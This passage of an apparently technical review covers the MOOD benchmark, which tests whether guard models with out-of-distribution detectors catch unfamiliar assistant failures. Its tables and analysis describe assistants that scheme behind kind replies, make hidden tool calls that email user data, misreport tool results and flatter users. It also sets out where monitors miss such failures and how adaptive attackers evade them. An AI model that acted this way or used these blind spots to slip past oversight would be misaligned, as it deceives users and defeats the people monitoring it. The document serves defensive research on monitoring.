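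These results fit the idea that broad pretraining helps a model separate what a text asks for from how it is written. They don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the general models are also much larger than most of the specialised ones. A model can also have both broad pretraining and training on safety examples, as Qwen3Guard does. Within families of general models, newer or larger versions flagged fewer harmless prompts in five of six comparisons but rarely caught more harmful ones.

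Broad pretraining also leaves gaps. When prompts were disguised in one way, 17 of the 19 systems tested caught fewer than half of the harmful ones. The other two caught at least half, but they also flagged most of the harmless prompts disguised the same way.

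## A controlled comparison of classifier, detector and wider training data

Commercial guard models train on large safety datasets, so an outside tester can rarely be sure that the training data didn't include a given kind of failure. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a narrow dataset and testing them on failures they had kept out of it. They used their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), to compare a guard model alone, the same model with OOD detectors, and guard models with wider training data.

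### Seven failures kept out of training

The training prompts come from HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations also used in T3's tests. Each example is a whole conversation, because an assistant can give a safe reply to an unsafe request. The guard models start from six pretrained language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All seven unfamiliar test sets contain failures by the assistant.

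| Test set | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | Answers an encoded question about sabotaging an aircraft |
| False tool reports | Misuses a tool or misreports its result | Announces a new playlist after the tool returned an error |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool without telling the user | Emails the user's data while checking whether 17 is prime |
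| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | Leaves a database open to tampering |
| Scheming | Writes out a hidden harmful plan, then replies kindly | Suggests that an angry driver walk along the road |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user extravagantly | Praises a user who claims to have killed 13 people |
| Controlling | Steers the user into harmful behaviour | Suggests lying to a shop to get a refund |

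To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues wrote a description of each failure and had a language model look for matches in the test sets and the guard models' training data. Between 92.8% and 100% of each test set matched its description, compared with 0.3% to 7.8% of the training data. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so neither feature would distinguish the failures.

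The 7.8% is for the controlling set, which also had the lowest match rate in its own test data. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the language model, but the mistakes they print all come from test sets. Controlling replies may therefore be less unfamiliar than the others. The main guard model also caught far more of this set than of any other unfamiliar set, which supports this interpretation.

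Some of the sets also change what counts as unsafe. A false report about a playlist is a failure, but it has little in common with the harmful answers in the training data. A guard model that accepts it may have processed the conversation correctly but had no training examples showing that such reports count as unsafe.

### Combining two scores

Feng and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar acceptable conversations. They held out 2,160 of these, so each threshold depends on about 22 high-scoring conversations, and the actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.4%.

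They tested two of the detectors described earlier. One is the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on acceptable conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token embedding from the embeddings of acceptable training conversations. They add the detector's score to the guard model's:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

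The weight $\lambda$ is the largest that does not lower recall on familiar harms at the 1% threshold. Choosing it this way requires no unfamiliar examples. With both detectors, $S_{\text{OOD}}$ is the average of their rescaled scores.

The table shows how this works with invented scores and $\lambda = 0.1$. Suppose the threshold is 0 for the guard model alone and 4 for the combined score.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score |
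|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, acceptable | −4 | 60 | 2 |
| Familiar, harmful | 3 | 65 | 9.5 |
| Unfamiliar, harmful | −3 | 85 | 5.5 |
| Unfamiliar, acceptable | −5 | 100 | 5 |

The guard model alone flags only the familiar harmful conversation. The combined score also flags the unfamiliar harmful conversation, but it does so because the conversation is unfamiliar, so it flags the unfamiliar acceptable one too.

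### Recall on familiar and unfamiliar failures

The table gives recall at 1% false positives for the guard model based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
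| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that both detectors together raise average recall across familiar and unfamiliar harms from 38.8% to 45.7%. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rises slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%, but the system still misses about three in five failures. Jailbreaks account for more than two fifths of the gain. On the tool and code sets, every version in the table catches fewer than one in ten failures.

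The detectors' benefit also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raises the reported average recall by 1.8 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, the guard model alone reaches 44.1%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raises this to 56.3%. An operator who raised the guard model's false positive rate on familiar text from 1% to 2% would gain nearly as much recall as one who added both detectors and kept the rate at 1%. The 0.5% and 2% figures come from an appendix in which the combined systems' results at 1% are up to 1.7 points below the main results.

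Mahalanobis distance helped this much with only one choice of embedding. Feng and colleagues tested the pretrained model and the fine-tuned guard model, each with three ways of turning token vectors into one embedding. The guard model's last-token vector gave an average of 44.8%, while the other five choices gave 39.3% to 40.6%, barely above the 38.8% without a detector. Feng and colleagues suggest that this vector works best because the classification head takes it as input, so training makes it especially informative about safety.

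They chose $\lambda$ without using unfamiliar data, but they compared embeddings on the unfamiliar test sets. If they chose the embedding from those results, the gain may be somewhat inflated. The same embedding also improved the other five guard models by 2.6 to 7.6 points, so selection probably does not explain most of the gain.

### Where each detector helps

To see why Mahalanobis distance helps more on some sets than others, Feng and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings from their guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B, varied most. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with acceptable ones towards one end and harmful ones towards the other.

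Sycophantic and controlling replies also fell along this line, and Mahalanobis distance improved their recall only a little. The tool and code failures lay further from the line, and their recall improved more in relative terms. This fits a linear head, whose score changes only as an embedding moves along the weight vector, so distance can add information about movement in other directions.

However, relative improvement can make small gains look large. A rise from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code is an infinite relative improvement, but the system still misses 97% of the failures. The largest absolute gains were on jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, and scheming, from 24.8% to 43.4%. The tool and code sets each gained about 3 points or less. The most unusual acceptable conversations set the threshold, so an embedding can lie visibly away from the line without being far enough from the average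 to exceed that threshold.

Feng and colleagues also note that a guard model can give unfamiliar text an embedding similar to those of familiar text, because fine-tuning may discard differences that did not matter for its training labels. A distance score computed from that embedding cannot detect a difference that the network has removed.

Another weakness of perplexity is that it averages over the whole conversation. It works well when many tokens are unusual, as in extravagant flattery, but a false tool report may contain only a few surprising tokens among hundreds of ordinary ones. This dilution would also explain why adding perplexity to Mahalanobis distance lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

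### Five guard models with the same blind spots

An ensemble of classifiers can sometimes reveal unfamiliar inputs, because its members may agree on familiar text and disagree elsewhere. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores. Average recall on the unfamiliar sets was 29.5%, slightly below the 31.3% for one model. The five models' scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single model.

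This is some evidence that the errors come mainly from the training data or the shared pretrained model rather than from leftover weights in the new heads. The test does not cover the pretrained weights, because every member started from the same ones.

### Detectors compared with a larger guard model

The smallest guard model with both detectors slightly outperformed one with about 20 times as many parameters and no detector. The reported averages are 36.7% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 36.0% for Qwen2.5 32B. Over the seven unfamiliar sets, they are 29.9% and 28.5%.

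The small system's lead comes from the scheming set. It caught 43.3% of scheming replies and the large guard model caught 24.8%, but the small guard model already caught 35.8% without any detector. Over the other six sets, the large guard model caught 29.1% and the small system 27.6%.

The result did not hold for Gemma, the other family of models. Gemma 2 2B with both detectors averaged 34.8%, less than the 38.8% for Gemma 2 9B alone. Larger Qwen guard models did better both with and without detectors, but the combined Gemma system fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma model needed different training settings. They expect the improvement with size to continue in production systems, but three sizes in one family are weak evidence for that.

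### What wider training data adds

Feng and colleagues next added some of the unfamiliar test sets to the training data. The benefit of variety is hard to measure because some of the sets resemble each other. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on false tool reports from 0.6% to 28.4%.

The researchers used two measures to separate the effect of varied training data from the effect of training data that resembles the test set. For each test set, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other sets. The first measure, which they call the union, counts a failure as caught if any of the six models flagged it. For the second, they trained a single "all-but-one" model on the original data plus all six sets. A training set that resembles the test set raises both measures. If the single model catches more than the union, it must have learned something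 from the mixture that none of the six models learned separately.

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the two-detector system for comparison.

| Test set | Original guard model | With both detectors | Union of six models | All-but-one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
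| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The mixture clearly helped with hidden tool calls and with scheming, where it helped in all six language models. On jailbreaks, the all-but-one model did worse than the union in five of the six. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on data diversity alone.

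Their comparison probably understates the value of variety, though. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of familiar acceptable conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. The actual rate is probably lower because similar models tend to make the same false alarms, but it is very likely above the all-but-one model's 1%. The all-but-one model would compare better if both had the same false positive rate.

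Wider training also beat the detectors on average in all six language models, but it had labelled examples of six other failures, which the detectors didn't need. Much of its lead comes from the two tool sets, which resemble each other. Over the other five sets, the Gemma 2 9B averages are 58.3% for the all-but-one model and 54.3% for the detectors, and scheming accounts for all of that difference. Nobody has yet reported results for all-but-one models combined with detectors, though a developer would probably want to use both.

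### False alarms on harmless Swahili

MOOD has only one set of unfamiliar but acceptable text, the conversations machine-translated into Swahili. At the same thresholds as before, the guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%.

MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so a model that accepts everything in Swahili would match the guard model's perfect score. The score therefore doesn't show that the guard model can distinguish harmful Swahili conversations from harmless ones.

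Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The false positive rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%.

A simplified calculation shows how so few examples could matter. Suppose the detector's reference set has 50,000 conversations with a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 away from the mean in that direction. Their distance is then 100. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about

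$$1 + \frac{20}{50{,}000} \times 100^2 = 5$$

and the distance falls to $100/\sqrt{5} \approx 45$. The squared displacement is so large that a tiny share of examples changes the variance a great deal. However, the detector becomes more tolerant of everything displaced in that direction, which may include harmful requests in Swahili.

The number of these false alarms depends on how much unfamiliar text a service receives. Suppose it handles 900,000 familiar and 100,000 unfamiliar acceptable conversations a day, and the unfamiliar ones trigger false alarms at the same rate as MOOD's Swahili set.

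| System | Familiar conversations flagged | Unfamiliar conversations flagged | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| With perplexity | 9,000 | 10,900 | 19,900 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 9,000 | 98,400 | 107,400 |
| With both | 9,000 | 97,800 | 106,800 |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 9,000 | 7,600 | 16,600 |

Reviewing 107,400 conversations at one minute each would take about 1,790 hours a day. If the service also received 1,000 unfamiliar harmful conversations, spread evenly over MOOD's seven kinds, Mahalanobis distance would catch about 68 more of them than the guard model alone, with roughly 1,450 extra false alarms for each additional one caught. With the 20 Swahili examples, there would be about 110 extra false alarms for each.

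Lowering the guard model's threshold is a strong alternative here. A 2% false positive rate would produce 18,000 false alarms on familiar conversations, close to the 16,600 in the last row, for a similar average recall. This assumes that the guard model would still flag almost no Swahili at that threshold, but Feng and colleagues did not report that result.

The repair with 20 examples also depends on all the unfamiliar traffic being of one kind. Real traffic might include dozens of languages, subjects and document formats, and someone would have to notice each one, confirm that it was harmless and add examples of it. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with two kinds of harmless text absent from their detectors' training data, everyday sentence-completion questions and requests for help. False positive rates on these ranged from 12% to 92%. They fell to at most 4.1% after the researchers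 adjusted the scores using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. Those examples came from the same two sources as the test data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the adjustment would work on a third source.

### Other monitors and adaptive evaders

MOOD has no harmless counterparts for most of its failures, such as conversations in which an assistant uses its tools honestly. A system that flags more tool conversations may be reacting to their format rather than to misbehaviour, as Fomin's probes did with emails. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs misbehaviour with benign examples in question answering, code and reasoning, and pairs like these would help to show which of the two a system is detecting.

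Feng and colleagues also tried models trained only to follow general instructions, which scored each conversation from 0 to 100 against written rules. The one based on Gemma 2 9B caught 50.1% of familiar harms. The other five caught 0.0% of every set, including the familiar harms. This would happen if more than 1% of acceptable conversations received the worst possible score, because no threshold could then flag only the top 1%. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of whether these models can recognise a failure.

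Other monitors of this kind can rank conversations well. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities as answers to questions about a text. Without training examples for the task, it had a median AUROC of 0.886 on 31 benchmarks of failures such as sycophancy, deception and prompt injection. But each question named the failure to look for, which a developer cannot do for a failure nobody has foreseen. A threshold that suited one benchmark did not suit others, so Guo and colleagues recommend setting it with ten labelled examples.

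MOOD does not include probes designed to detect misbehaviour. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* describes linear probes for 18 signs of misaligned thinking. They reach an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks outside their training data and produce few false positives on ordinary conversations. Measuring their recall at a 1% false positive rate on MOOD's test sets would show how they compare with a guard model and a detector.

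MOOD's narrow training data makes it a controlled test but also limits what it can show about commercial guard models. Qwen3Guard-Gen was trained on about 14 times as many examples, covering far more kinds of harm, so its training data would cover some of the failures that are unfamiliar in MOOD. Detectors might add less to such a model, or they might add as much on failures its developers had not foreseen.

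The failures in MOOD are also fixed conversations that nobody adapted to the systems under test. An attacker who knew how the system worked would try to keep both the guard model's score and the detector's score low. The four detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested against adaptive attackers caught at most 28% of evasive prompts, so the system's recall against such an attacker would probably be much lower than its 70% on MOOD's jailbreaks.
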